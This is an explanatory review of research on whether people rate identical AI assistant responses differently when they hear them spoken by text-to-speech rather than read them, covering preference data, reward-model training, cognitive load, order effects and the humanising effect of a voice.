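# Do people judge the same AI responses differently when they hear them spoken rather than read them?

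## What it means to judge the same AI response by ear and by eye

AI assistants answer questions in writing, and many also answer aloud through phones and smart speakers. A response's modality is the form in which a person receives it, which here is either text or speech. Developers improve assistants by asking people to judge responses, and most of those people have read the responses rather than listened to them. Experiments can test whether people would judge the same words differently if they heard them, but "judge differently" can mean several things, and each is a separate question.

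Suppose that someone asks an assistant how long to boil an egg and gets this answer:

> It depends on how firm you want the yolk. Lower the eggs into boiling water, then wait:
>
> - Soft: 6 minutes
> - Medium: 8 minutes
> - Hard: 11 minutes
>
> Move the eggs to cold water straight away, or they will keep cooking. (Times are for large eggs from the fridge.)

Before reading this response, a reader sees that it is short, has three options and ends with a note in brackets. Someone who wants a hard yolk can go straight to the third option. A listener hears the same 47 words in order, with the soft and medium times first and no sign of how much is left. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) base their experiment in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* on this contrast, noting that readers can go back, skip or dwell on a point, while speech continues whether or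 not the listener has kept up.

The speed of the spoken answer depends on the voice. Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written words into spoken audio. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured four TTS voices at between 131 and 200 words a minute. At those speeds the egg answer lasts 14 to 21 seconds. The voice also has a pitch and an apparent sex, which the written answer lacks. Written answers can include formatting that a voice cannot say, and Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, give bullet lists and brackets as typical examples from chatbots.

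### Two ways to produce a spoken answer

Most voice assistants in practical use are chains of separate programs, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026). One program transcribes the user's speech, a text model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech program reads it aloud. An end-to-end model instead takes in audio and generates audio directly. *C3* (2025), a set of tests for spoken dialogue models, notes that transcription removes the user's intonation before the text model receives the message. Each step in the chain also adds delay. But the chain produces a written reply that developers can inspect before anyone hears it, so OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* suggests it for cases where an answer needs approval first. OpenAI also offers a hybrid, in which one model conducts the spoken conversation and passes the reasoning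 to a separate system.

A chain is convenient for experiments because the written reply exists before the speech does. A researcher can show the text to one group and have TTS read it to another, or change the voice without changing the words. An end-to-end model produces the wording and delivery together, so if a researcher asks it the same question in writing, it will probably word the answer differently. Its speech can be transcribed, but then someone has to choose the punctuation and layout, and the transcript loses whatever the model conveyed by tone. The hybrid has much the same problem, since one model does the reasoning and another does the talking.

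Even with TTS, researchers need to check that the spoken words match the text, because the software can garble a name or drop a phrase. Broukhim and colleagues reviewed all their clips by hand and replaced the faulty ones. When they later tried other voices, they transcribed every new clip and compared it with the transcript of the original. Using TTS to keep the words identical also limits the results to chained systems. Extending them to models that generate speech directly requires a separate argument.

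### How people's judgements become training data

Preference data record which responses people rated higher or chose. To collect them, a developer gives a rater a prompt, such as the egg question, and two responses to it. The rater may score each response separately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training models with such data, gives the example of a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The rating gap is the difference between a rater's scores for two responses to the same prompt.

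The person may instead compare the two responses directly. Some forms offer only A or B, while others offer degrees of preference. A five-point scale has room for a tie in the middle, but an eight-point scale has no midpoint and forces a choice. Studies can ask for both scores and comparisons. Broukhim and colleagues had raters place each response on a slider from 1 to 100, with the number hidden, then choose A, B or a tie, and optionally give a reason. Developers can also derive choices from scores by counting the higher-scored response as the winner, but they must decide how small a gap counts as a tie.

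A rater's preference for a response does not show that the response is correct. Lambert points out that the chosen response is only better than the alternative on offer, and both may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that raters work under instructions and time pressure, and may reward confidence in an incorrect answer.

A reward model is a model trained on preference data to score responses; its scores then guide the further training of the assistant. It is usually a language model that developers have altered to output a single number. They give it the chosen and the rejected response to the same prompt and adjust it until the chosen one tends to score higher. The quantity they try to make small is the pairwise loss:

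loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score for a response, log is the natural logarithm, and σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Say the model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose B, the difference becomes −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training then pushes B's score up and A's down. A tie can be labeled as one half, as *RENEW* (2026) describes. The loss is then the average of the two losses above, 0.81, and it would be smallest if A and B had equal scores.

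The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Its usual form also leaves out how strongly the rater preferred one response. Lambert describes reducing ratings to a winner and a loser as the common practice, which gives a rating gap of 3 the same label as a gap of 60, although some variants use the size of the preference. The loss does depend on which response won, so if readers pick A and listeners would have picked B, a reward model trained on the readers' label learns to score the wrong response higher for a voice product.

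Readers supplied most of the labels because chatbots began as text products. The labelling screens that Lambert reproduces show written conversations with written answers to choose between. Cho and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers trained the instruction-following models of the time only on textual preferences. In *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched about 500 papers and found only 30 that applied preference learning to any kind of audio, including music.

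Some projects do use listeners, but often to judge something other than the answers. In *UniSRM* (2026), three annotators hear both samples of each pair in full, but both samples are renderings of the same text, so the annotators compare only the delivery. Many speech projects convert text datasets to audio with TTS, on the assumption that what suited readers will suit listeners.

### Five senses of "judging differently"

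Suppose readers give answer A an average score of 70 out of 100 and answer B an average of 60. The table shows four ways listeners' scores might differ from readers' scores. All the numbers are invented.

| What changes | Readers: A, B | Listeners: A, B | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70, 60 | 78, 68 | A wins by 10 |
| Use of the scale | 70, 60 | 67, 63 | A wins; the overall average is 65 |
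| Winner | 70, 60 | 60, 70 | The overall average is 65; the gap is 10 |
| Reasons | 70, 60 | 70, 60 | Every score |

If two answers each score eight points higher when people hear them than when they read them, people still prefer the same answer, so pairwise training data do not change. But a company that compared the average ratings of its voice and text assistants could wrongly conclude from the shift that the voice assistant gave better answers.

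If listeners use a narrower range of the scale than readers, both groups still score the same response higher, but the listeners' gap may be small enough to count as a tie. For example, if any gap below five points is a tie, A can beat B among readers but tie with B among listeners.

When listeners and readers pick different winners, the preference label reverses, but averages can hide this. Suppose that, compared with readers, listeners lean towards A on half the prompts and towards B on the other half. The two groups may then have the same average preference while disagreeing about many individual pairs. It is just as easy to mistake ordinary disagreement among raters for an effect of listening. Researchers measure how consistently raters judge with the intraclass correlation (the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rated). Even two random halves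 of the same group of readers will pick different winners on some prompts. The rate at which such halves agree is the noise floor, and a disagreement between readers and listeners means little until researchers compare it with that rate.

Readers and listeners can give the same scores for different reasons. Readers might prefer A because its three cooking times are in a neat list, while listeners might prefer it because its wording is plain. If a developer then rewrote A without the list, readers would no longer prefer it but listeners still would, and nobody could have predicted that from the scores.

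The remaining sense of judging is error detection, which means accepting correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones. González and colleagues separate this from opinion by having participants decide whether to trust the system on each answer. For example, readers and listeners might each judge 20 correct and 20 incorrect answers, and both groups might accept 16 of the correct ones. If readers accept 4 of the incorrect answers and listeners accept 8, readers have made the right decision 80% of the time and listeners 70%. Both groups could still have given the full set of answers the same average score for quality.

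The ability to catch mistakes is different from message credibility, which is how true, accurate and believable a person finds the content of a message. Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, measured credibility by asking people how well words such as "believable" and "accurate" described what they had just read or heard. Such ratings can go up without anyone getting worse at catching mistakes. Listeners might rate every answer, right or wrong, half a point more credible than readers do and still reject the same ones.

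### Changing the modality and nothing else

To find out whether modality causes any of these differences, a researcher has to vary only the modality. Someone who reads an answer and then hears it already knows what it contains the second time, may have already spotted its mistake, and may repeat the earlier score to be consistent. Broukhim and colleagues therefore assigned each participant at random to either text or audio "to prevent cross-condition contamination". Gaiser and Utz also randomised people between the two modalities.

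When separate groups rate the text and the audio, one group may happen to contain stricter raters. Random assignment evens this out on average, but does so reliably only with enough people. Cho and colleagues instead had every annotator complete both a text task and an audio task, in random order, so that a strict rater would be strict in both. This gives better calibration, with some risk that the first task affects ratings in the second. Random order spreads that risk evenly over the two modalities but does not remove it.

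The screens and questions also need to match. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, both groups read the earlier conversation as text, met the two responses one at a time, and used the same sliders. Listeners could not skip ahead on the first playing, but they could replay a clip as often as they liked, just as readers could reread. The only extra item for listeners was a rating of the audio quality. A difference in pace remained, and no design can remove it entirely, because people hear speech at a fixed pace. Speech also always comes in some voice, so an experiment that uses a single voice measures the effect of hearing that voice. Only repeating the experiment with other voices can show how much of the effect was particular to the first.

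Other differences are avoidable, and they make results harder to interpret. Gaiser and Utz used identical wording for both groups, but told one group that the answers came from a new search engine and the other that they came from a smart speaker. If credibility differs, the cause could be the sound of a voice or what people already think of smart speakers. Showing some people the smart speaker's answers as text would help to separate the two. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, compared text alone with speech and text together, which tests the effect of adding a voice to text that listeners can still read. Comparing a company's voice assistant with its chatbot is a bigger problem because the voice assistant may well give shorter answers, so the wording changes along with the modality. Such a comparison can help someone choose between the two products,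 but it can't isolate the effect of hearing the answers.

Using the same words for both is not quite neutral either, because they were written for either reading or listening. Broukhim and colleagues used responses that language models had written for the screen, so their listeners heard written text read aloud. Testing speech at its best would require answers worded for the ear, so the spoken and written versions would differ.

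## Why hearing and reading could lead to different judgements

Listening to an answer differs from reading the same words because a listener has to remember what has already been said, and also hears a voice, which people normally associate with a person. Psychologists studied both differences long before chatbots existed, mostly with school lessons, survey questions and job applications. Their results give several reasons to expect people to judge spoken and written AI responses differently, though some of those reasons imply opposite effects.

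### Holding speech in memory

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about, but it can hold only a few new items, and only for a short time. Cognitive load theory, an account of learning developed by the psychologist John Sweller, concerns how much working memory a task uses. This depends less on length than on how many things a person must consider together to make sense of any of them. The answer about boiling eggs uses little, because the time for a hard yolk makes sense without the other two. An answer that compares two phone contracts uses more, because listeners must remember the first contract's price, length and data allowance until they hear the second's.

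A reader can look back at figures that stay on the screen. The transient information effect is the loss of learning when information disappears before people have had time to process it. In *The Relationship Between Cognitive Offloading and the Transient Information Effect*, Chen, Allen and Waterman (2026) connect this effect with cognitive offloading, which means storing information in one's surroundings instead of in one's head. A written answer is already in the reader's surroundings, but a listener would have to take notes.

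Leahy and Sweller (2016), in *Cognitive load theory and the effects of transient information*, tested the effect on teenage boys who were learning to read contour maps. The boys watched slides of a map. Some read the explanations on the slides, and others heard them. Each slide stayed up equally long for both groups, so readers had no extra time, but they could reread the text while a slide was showing. The researchers also varied how much each slide contained. The long version had nine slides averaging 52 words each, and the short version spread the same content over 29 slides averaging 15 words each.

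In the first experiment, with 71 pupils, those who read the long slides scored higher on a ten-question test than those who heard them. The listeners also rated the long version as harder than the readers did. With the short slides, readers and listeners did about equally well. In the second experiment, with 100 pupils at another school, the researchers cut the short version into even smaller pieces, about 13 words to a slide, and the listeners scored higher than the readers. Readers again did better with the long version, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The same researchers had found the transient information effect with primary school children in *Cognitive load theory, modality of presentation and the transient information effect* (2011).

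These experiments had only 14 to 28 pupils in each group, too few to establish the length at which speech becomes a disadvantage. The benefit of short speech also probably depended on the map. Listeners could keep their eyes on it, while readers had to look back and forth between the map and the text. Someone who asks a smart speaker a question usually has nothing to look at, so long spoken AI answers are likely to have the same disadvantage, but short ones are unlikely to have the same benefit. Leahy and Sweller also left the written formulas on the slides for the listeners, because they considered formulas unintelligible by ear alone. Chatbot answers often include formulas, code and tables.

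The theory predicts that listening to an AI response is only slightly harder than reading it when the response is short or its parts stand alone, and that the difference grows as the response gets longer and its parts depend more on one another. A listener who loses track of a response may rate it lower for being hard to follow. But a listener who remembers only the gist of two responses may also rate them more alike than a reader would. Length bias, the tendency to rate longer responses higher regardless of content, could be weaker among listeners or even reverse, because longer responses take more effort to follow and listeners cannot skim them.

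### How much people understand by ear

Still, people seem to understand speech about as well as text on average. Clinton-Lisell (2021) combined 46 studies, with 4,687 participants, that compared reading comprehension with listening comprehension. Readers scored 0.07 standard deviations higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even if a difference of that size is real, the average reader would score higher than only about 53% of listeners.

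When readers could go at their own pace, they had an advantage of 0.13, which was only just statistically significant. When the experimenter set the pace, listeners were ahead by an estimated 0.32, but the estimate was so uncertain that the difference could easily be due to chance. The type of question made a clearer difference. Readers and listeners did equally well on literal questions, which ask what the text said, but readers were ahead by 0.36 on questions that required an inference, meaning the average reader did better than about 64% of listeners.

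People read chatbot answers at their own pace, so the small estimate of 0.13 is the most relevant. The contrast between literal and inferential questions is more useful for predicting how people will judge AI answers. Suppose an assistant suggests a two-hour museum tour at 10:30 and a train at noon. Someone who hears the plan will probably remember both times as well as someone who reads it, but the reader is more likely to work out that the tour ends too late to catch the train. If so, listeners should judge simple factual answers much as readers do, and differ more over plans, arguments and explanations, where quality depends on how the parts fit together.

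The older research that González and colleagues reviewed is less favourable to listening. Some of it found that people recall less after listening than after reading, and that some listeners gained less from hearing a passage again than readers gain from rereading. Another study found that the best length for listening material is between 30 seconds and two minutes, after which concentration slips. Much of that work involved people learning a foreign language, for whom listening is unusually hard. But González and colleagues expected the limit to be shorter for users of voice assistants, who may be on the move or otherwise distracted. Most raters do not have these distractions, so a rater in a quiet room with a replay button may cope well with a spoken answer that someone who is cooking would lose track of.

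### Less critical thinking

Memory load cannot easily explain a difference that appears with a single sentence. Geipel and Keysar (2022), in *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, asked people trivia questions, some of which contained a mistake. A well-known example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People typically answer "two", although it was Noah who took the animals. The 89 participants in the analysis each read 15 questions and heard another 15, with five faulty questions in each set. The researchers told them that some questions might be wrong and gave them a button to say so. Participants caught 53% of the faulty questions when reading and 43% when listening.

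Geipel and Keysar propose that listening encourages intuitive answers, while reading encourages analysis. Children learn to speak without lessons, and people use speech mostly for casual exchanges. Reading takes years of instruction and is used more for school, work and official documents. In four further experiments, they found the same pattern with puzzles and logical arguments, including among Chinese speakers. One puzzle asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. The intuitive answer is first, but the correct answer is second.

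The results of the trivia experiment could have other explanations. Readers set their own pace, so they could pause over a suspicious name, while listeners had to keep up with the speaker. The size of the gap also depended heavily on whether people read first or listened first, so answering the first set of questions may have changed how they approached the second.

If the effect carries over to AI answers, more listeners than readers will miss a plausible mistake, even in a short answer. This difference is most likely to appear with mistakes that closely resemble the truth, as Moses resembles Noah, such as a date in the right decade but the wrong year, or a medicine whose name sounds like the correct one. People can reject an obviously absurd answer without analysing it, so whether they hear or read it should matter less.

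### Choosing between two spoken answers

When people choose between two responses, the order of the options can affect the choice. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, proposed that the direction of this bias depends on whether people read or hear the options. People who read a list tend to favor the early options because they think hardest about those and are still thinking about them when they reach the later ones. They also tend to look for reasons to accept an option rather than reasons to reject it, and many settle for the first one that seems good enough.

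Listening should produce the opposite bias, a tendency to favour the option presented last, called the recency effect. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts the listener's thoughts about the one before. Only the last option is followed by silence, so listeners think about it the most, and it is also the freshest in their memory.

Krosnick and Alwin's experiment tested only the prediction about reading. In a 1984 American survey, interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked them to choose the three most desirable. Two-thirds saw one order and the rest saw the reverse. When honesty was third on the card, 66% chose it, compared with 48% when it was eleventh. The share choosing good manners fell from 26% when it was first to 10% when it was last. People with less education and smaller vocabularies favored the earlier qualities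 more strongly.

*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls. Each question had two options, and about half the respondents, chosen at random, heard them in the reverse order. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points from coming second instead of first. At that average, the second of two equally popular options would get about 51% of the choices. There was a statistically significant bias towards the second option in 19% of the experiments and towards the first in under 2%.

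That is a small effect, but some of the conditions that increased it also occur when people rate AI responses. It was 1.9 points larger when the options were full sentences than when they were single words. It was also larger for harder questions and grew as people answered more questions, and raters often work through dozens of pairs. However, the effect averaged only 0.57 points among people with at least some college education, so it may also depend on whom a developer recruits.

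A spoken AI response can last 20 seconds or more, far longer than a typical poll option, so the polls don't show how large this bias would be for AI responses. But the theory predicts that listeners choosing between two long answers will lean towards the second more than readers will. Randomising the order keeps the bias from favouring either answer overall, but listeners would still disagree more with each other because some hear A last and others hear B last. This would lower both the winner agreement between readers and listeners and the noise floor among listeners.

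The polls also suggest a way to reduce the bias. Some questions sounded complete before the options began, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" The bias was 1.5 points smaller for these than for questions worded so that people would know to wait for all the options. Holbrook and colleagues reasoned that people start to form an answer during the pause after the first sentence. Asking listeners to score the first AI response before they hear the second might reduce the bias in a similar way, since they would already have a view of the first.

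Comparing two spoken responses is hard, whichever one plays first. If two answers about boiling eggs are identical except that one gives 11 minutes for a hard yolk and the other gives 13, a reader can look from one to the other and see the difference immediately. A listener has to remember the first number until the second clip reaches the same point, or replay both clips and wait for the number in each. Listeners may therefore call more pairs a tie, or choose based on general impressions such as tone and brevity.

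In 2000, Anastasios Tombros and Fabio Crestani gave people short descriptions of documents and asked whether each document was relevant to a search. People judged relevance less well when they heard the descriptions than when they read them on a screen. This task resembles rating an AI answer more closely than a comprehension test does, because judging relevance and rating an answer both involve deciding whether a text meets a need.

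### A voice as a sign of a mind

Memory and attention mostly put listeners at a disadvantage, but listeners also hear changes in pitch and pace that readers do not get. Schroeder and Epley (2015), in *The Sound of Intellect*, proposed that listeners take this variation as evidence of an active mind. They recorded 18 business students each making a short case to an employer for being hired. Visitors to a Chicago museum then played the employer. Each visitor watched one recording, heard only the sound or read a transcript, and rated how competent, thoughtful and intelligent the candidate seemed compared with an average applicant, from −5 to 5. For the same words, the candidates averaged 0.91 among listeners and −0.70 among readers. Adding the video to the sound made no measurable difference.

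Transcripts of speech can be awkward to read, which might have put the readers at a disadvantage. Schroeder and Epley therefore ran a second experiment that included pitches the students had written. Listeners still rated the candidates higher (1.12) than people who read transcripts (0.35) or the written pitches (0.31). The difference between hearing a pitch and reading its transcript was about half as large as in the first experiment.

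Their next experiment is the closest to text-to-speech. Four actors read aloud pitches that the students had written to be read, as most chatbot answers are. Listeners rated the candidates' intellect about 2.3 on average, while readers rated it about 1.4. Listeners were also more willing to hire the candidates, but their overall impression was not reliably better. When museum visitors replaced the actors, listeners gave higher ratings than readers on all three measures. In a final experiment, professional recruiters also preferred candidates they heard.

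However, these participants were rating a person, and someone can think a speaker is intelligent without thinking the answer is good. Each participant also judged only one pitch, so the experiments do not show whether a voice changes which of two pitches people prefer. All the results come from the same 18 candidates, or similar ones, talking about themselves. Sounding thoughtful matters a lot on that subject, but it may matter less in answering a simple factual question, such as how long to boil an egg.

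Delivery seems to matter as well as the presence of a voice. Schroeder and Epley describe related experiments in which they told some actors to put little feeling into a speech. These actors spoke in a near monotone, and listeners thought the speaker less thoughtful than when actors spoke as if the words were their own. In work published in 2016, the same researchers added a human voice to a computer-generated script. People who heard the script were more likely than people who read it to think a human had written it, but this effect disappeared when the speech lacked natural variation in pace and intonation. An expressive synthetic voice may therefore improve people's impression of an AI answer more than a flat one, which may have little effect.

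The effect may also depend on whether people agree with what they hear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind It* describes experiments that Schroeder, Epley and Michael Kardas published in 2017. In the first, six people recorded their real opinions on abortion, the war in Afghanistan, or rap versus country music. Other people then watched or heard a recording, or read a transcript. Those who disagreed judged the speaker more rational and warmer if they had heard the voice than if they had read the words. Two experiments on the 2016 presidential election gave the same result, and one also gave preliminary evidence that spoken messages were more persuasive. When people agreed with the speaker, the results were less consistent.

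Schroeder and Epley cite earlier research in which people were more likely to attribute thoughts and feelings to a machine if it had a human voice. Listeners may discount an AI assistant's voice as evidence of a mind because they know the assistant is a program, but this research suggests that they don't discount it entirely. If they don't, spoken answers should get higher scores for qualities such as competence and thoughtfulness. The gain might be largest when an assistant contradicts the user.

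Hearing responses spoken does not necessarily change which one people prefer, since both responses in a comparison usually have the same voice. The voice would change the preference only if it suited one response better than the other. For example, it might help a conversational answer more than a list, because people do not usually speak in lists.

### Persuasion and rules of thumb

Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly found in 1976 that whether a message was more persuasive written or spoken depended on how hard it was to follow. They gave students an easy or a difficult version of a persuasive message in writing, on audiotape or on videotape. Students who read the difficult version understood it better and were more persuaded by it than those who heard or watched it. All groups understood the easy version equally well, but the video persuaded students most, followed by the audio and then the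 text.

In 1983, Chaiken and Eagly varied how likeable a communicator was. The likeable communicator was more persuasive on tape than in writing, while the unlikeable one was more persuasive in writing. Chaiken and Eagly attributed this to tape drawing attention to the communicator, which gives people's opinion of the communicator more weight. If so, people could rate an AI answer lower when they hear it because they dislike the voice's tone or accent, or the audio quality.

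In 2008, the media researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed a general model of such effects, called the MAIN model. The letters stand for modality, agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. According to the model, each of these features of a technology can trigger a rule of thumb that people use to judge credibility without examining the content closely. One is the realism heuristic, by which people trust content more when it resembles direct experience of the world. Speech is closer to face-to-face conversation than text is, so this heuristic predicts that people will find a spoken answer more credible than a written one.

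People could also apply other rules to the same answer. An obviously synthetic voice may remind them that the source is a machine, which some people consider objective and others distrust. A novel or distracting voice could trigger still other rules. The model doesn't predict which rule people will apply, so almost any result can be explained with it afterwards. It is more useful for choosing what to vary in an experiment, such as the label on the device and the naturalness of the voice, than for predicting that speech will be more credible.

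### Where the mechanisms conflict

When a long answer is spoken rather than read, cognitive load should lower its rating, while the humanising effect of a voice should raise it. Chaiken and Eagly's first experiment suggests that which effect is larger depends on how difficult the answer is. A short, plain answer takes up little memory, so the voice should have the larger effect and listeners should give higher scores than readers. As answers become longer and more complicated, the load grows, and at some point readers should start to give the higher scores.

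The evidence leaves it very uncertain how long an answer must be before reading has the advantage over listening. In one of Leahy and Sweller's experiments, pupils had trouble with slides of about 52 spoken words. The research that González and colleagues reviewed had an upper limit of two minutes, which is about 300 words at an ordinary speaking pace. Many AI answers fall between those lengths. If an experiment mixed short and long answers, listeners' higher scores for the short ones could cancel out readers' higher scores for the long ones, so researchers should analyse the results by length.

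The predictions are much more consistent for error detection. Memory load, intuitive thinking and trust in a humanlike voice should all lead listeners to accept more wrong answers than readers do. That makes this the safest prediction, but a difference in error detection would not show which mechanism caused it. Listeners' ratings of the answers could help to distinguish the mechanisms. If listeners miss a mistake, memory load is the more likely cause when they complain that the answer was hard to follow, and trust in the voice is more likely when they describe it as clear and thoughtful.

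When listeners choose between two responses, memory load and the recency effect can also conflict. Memory load favours the shorter response and recency favours the second, so they work against each other when the longer response comes second. The voice should help both responses about equally. Researchers could separate these effects by playing each pair in one order to some listeners and in the reverse order to others, using both a flat voice and an expressive one. A preference for the shorter response in both orders would point to memory load, while a preference for whichever response came last would point to recency. Both preferences should remain with the flat voice, but any gain from a humanising voice should shrink or disappear.

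## How listeners and readers rate the same responses

In two experiments, readers and listeners rated the quality of identical AI responses. Cho and colleagues had people rate one response at a time on qualities such as helpfulness and length, and listeners' ratings were about the same as readers' or lower. Broukhim and colleagues had people score two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and listeners gave higher scores than readers. The responses in the first experiment were probably about three times as long, which may be one reason for the difference.

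### Long answers, marked one at a time

Cho and colleagues took requests from a public collection that people had written for training language models. They removed requests that people were unlikely to make aloud, such as summarising an attached article. They then drew 80 at random from the rest, which included "Why can camels survive for long without water?" and "How do I start running?" OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the answers, and Amazon's text-to-speech service, Polly, read them aloud. Listeners also heard the request, and they saw the survey only after playing the whole exchange.

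Three annotators marked each answer from 0 to 2 on six criteria. For helpfulness, the marks meant "not helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "helpful". For length and amount of information, 2 meant the right amount, and an answer could lose marks for giving too much or too little.

| Criterion | Average when read | Average when heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
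| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

The last three differences are statistically significant. Length has the largest drop and the strongest evidence (p < 0.01). The other two reach only p < 0.05, which is less convincing when six criteria are tested. As cognitive load theory predicts, almost all the low marks for length and information were for excess: 90% of those for length meant that the answer was too long, and 87.5% of those for information meant that it contained too much.

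The matching marks for relevance, helpfulness and correctness are weaker evidence than they look. Readers' average for helpfulness was 1.95 out of 2, so at least 95% of their marks were the maximum. Speech could hardly have raised that average, and could have lowered it only if listeners marked more answers as merely "somewhat helpful". A listener might find an answer slightly less helpful and still give it the top mark. A finer scale, or asking people to choose between two good answers, could have picked up a smaller difference.

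The correctness marks are also a poor test of error detection, because they record whether an answer seemed accurate to the annotators, and nearly all the answers did. Such a test would need many wrong answers.

Listeners sometimes marked an answer down for its length but still gave it full marks for helpfulness. This happened in at least 23% of cases, since at least 28% of their marks for length were below the maximum, compared with at most 5% of their marks for helpfulness. The survey asked about length directly, and people may notice a fault when asked about it that would not otherwise affect their opinion much.

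These answers were probably long. In a later test in the same paper, a newer version of GPT-4 averaged 182 words on requests of this kind. An answer of that length takes about 69 seconds to speak at 158 words a minute, the speed of the main voice Broukhim and colleagues used.

### Shorter answers, scored in pairs

Broukhim and colleagues took their responses from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, about 1,400 people held written conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep each answer within 50 words, partly so that length would not sway the scores. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a reanalysis of the dataset, reports that the first answers in a conversation still had a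 median length of 57 words. An answer of that length takes about 22 seconds to hear.

Broukhim and colleagues chose 100 prompts, with two responses to each, from PRISM conversations in which people could ask about anything. They left out conversations meant to be about personal values or controversial subjects. They made sure that 25 of the pairs differed in length by at least 449 characters, roughly half a minute of speech. Otherwise, few pairs would have differed enough to test for length bias.

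Many of the other pairs were probably hard to tell apart. Sixty-four of the 100 prompts came after the first exchange in a conversation, when PRISM took both responses from the model that the user had scored highest. Kirk and colleagues report that responses from the same model are more alike in style and content than responses from different models, and that users gave them closer scores.

Kokoro, an open-source text-to-speech program, read all 200 responses in the same female voice, which the researchers chose because it was neutral and clear. They recruited 106 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and assigned half to listen and half to read. An attention check at the start paired a sensible response with a nonsensical one. Seven listeners and five readers preferred the nonsensical response and were excluded, leaving 46 listeners and 48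 readers. Each person rated 20 pairs, so every response received about nine scores from each group.

By chance, the readers were about five years older on average than the listeners and more likely to have a degree (60% compared with 44%). The differences between readers and listeners remained when Broukhim and colleagues adjusted their main analysis for education. The table gives the main results.

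| Measure | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating gap when choosing a winner | 41.7 | 27.9 |
| Median rating gap when choosing a winner | 34 | 20 |
| Average rating gap when declaring a tie | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Extra points for a response one standard deviation longer | 4.92 | 3.52 |
| Average time per pair | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |
| Reported difficulty, out of 5 | 2.45 | 2.50 |

### Higher scores and smaller gaps

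On average, listeners scored the same responses 6.2 points higher than readers did. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 11.3, so the true difference could be trivial or substantial. With fewer than 50 people in each group, a few unusually strict readers could account for some of the difference.

The people who had the original conversations also read their answers. In the revised version of the paper, the readers' scores closely match the original users' scores, while the listeners' scores are higher. This suggests that listeners are generous, not that readers are strict. But in an earlier version, the listeners' scores were the closer match, so this comparison deserves only a little weight.

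The higher scores fit Schroeder and Epley's theory that a voice makes the source of a message seem more thoughtful. Sound quality may also have mattered. Listeners rated the audio of each clip as well as the answer, and when they rated the audio one standard deviation better, they scored the answer 7.8 points higher. A pleasant voice may improve people's opinion of an answer, or people may rate the audio higher when they like the answer. Asking for both ratings on the same screen could also have encouraged listeners to make them agree.

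Readers and listeners differed most clearly in how far apart they rated the two responses. When readers chose a winner, they scored it an average of 41.7 points above the other response, compared with 27.9 points for listeners. Broukhim and colleagues call this gap the decision threshold. A randomly chosen gap from a reader is larger than one from a listener about 65% of the time.

Listeners' higher scores and smaller gaps may both come from rating the rejected response much more generously than readers did, while rating the preferred one about the same. In the researchers' statistical model, a response of typical length scores about 67 points with readers and 73.5 with listeners, averaged over both positions in a pair. If those averages also hold for the pairs in which people chose a winner, half the gap between winner and loser lies above the average and half below it. The estimated scores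 are then about 88 for a typical winner and 46 for a typical loser among readers, and 87 and 60 among listeners.

This calculation is rough, because the pairs that people called ties may have had higher or lower scores than the rest. If it is about right, it is less likely that the voice made every answer seem more intelligent, since that should have raised the winners' scores too, although winners at 88 had little room to rise. Listeners may instead have overlooked or forgotten some of the faults that readers marked down. They could also have been reluctant to give low scores to a friendly voice, whatever they thought of the answer.

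Listeners might also use a narrower part of the scale, in which case a listener's gap of 28 points could express as strong a preference as a reader's gap of 42. To test this, Broukhim and colleagues divided each gap by the standard deviation of that person's own scores, so that someone who kept every score between 60 and 80 would not appear indecisive just for that reason. They did this for two sets of 30 prompts they had chosen for follow-up experiments. In the first set, the listeners' gaps were 29% smaller than the readers' before the adjustment and 21% smaller after it. In the second, they were 43% smaller before and 21% smaller after.

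How people use the scale therefore explains only part of the difference, though a good part of it in the second set. The adjustment may even remove too much, because a person who sees little difference between the two responses in each pair will give less varied scores overall. Dividing by that variation hides some of the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

The remaining difference could mean that responses seem more alike by ear, as they would if listeners remembered only the gist. But listeners agreed with each other at least as well as readers did, and they would have agreed less if they had been guessing. They also did not declare more ties than readers, which they might have done if comparing two clips from memory were very hard. On one of the sets of 30 prompts, readers declared a tie 36% of the time and listeners 34%.

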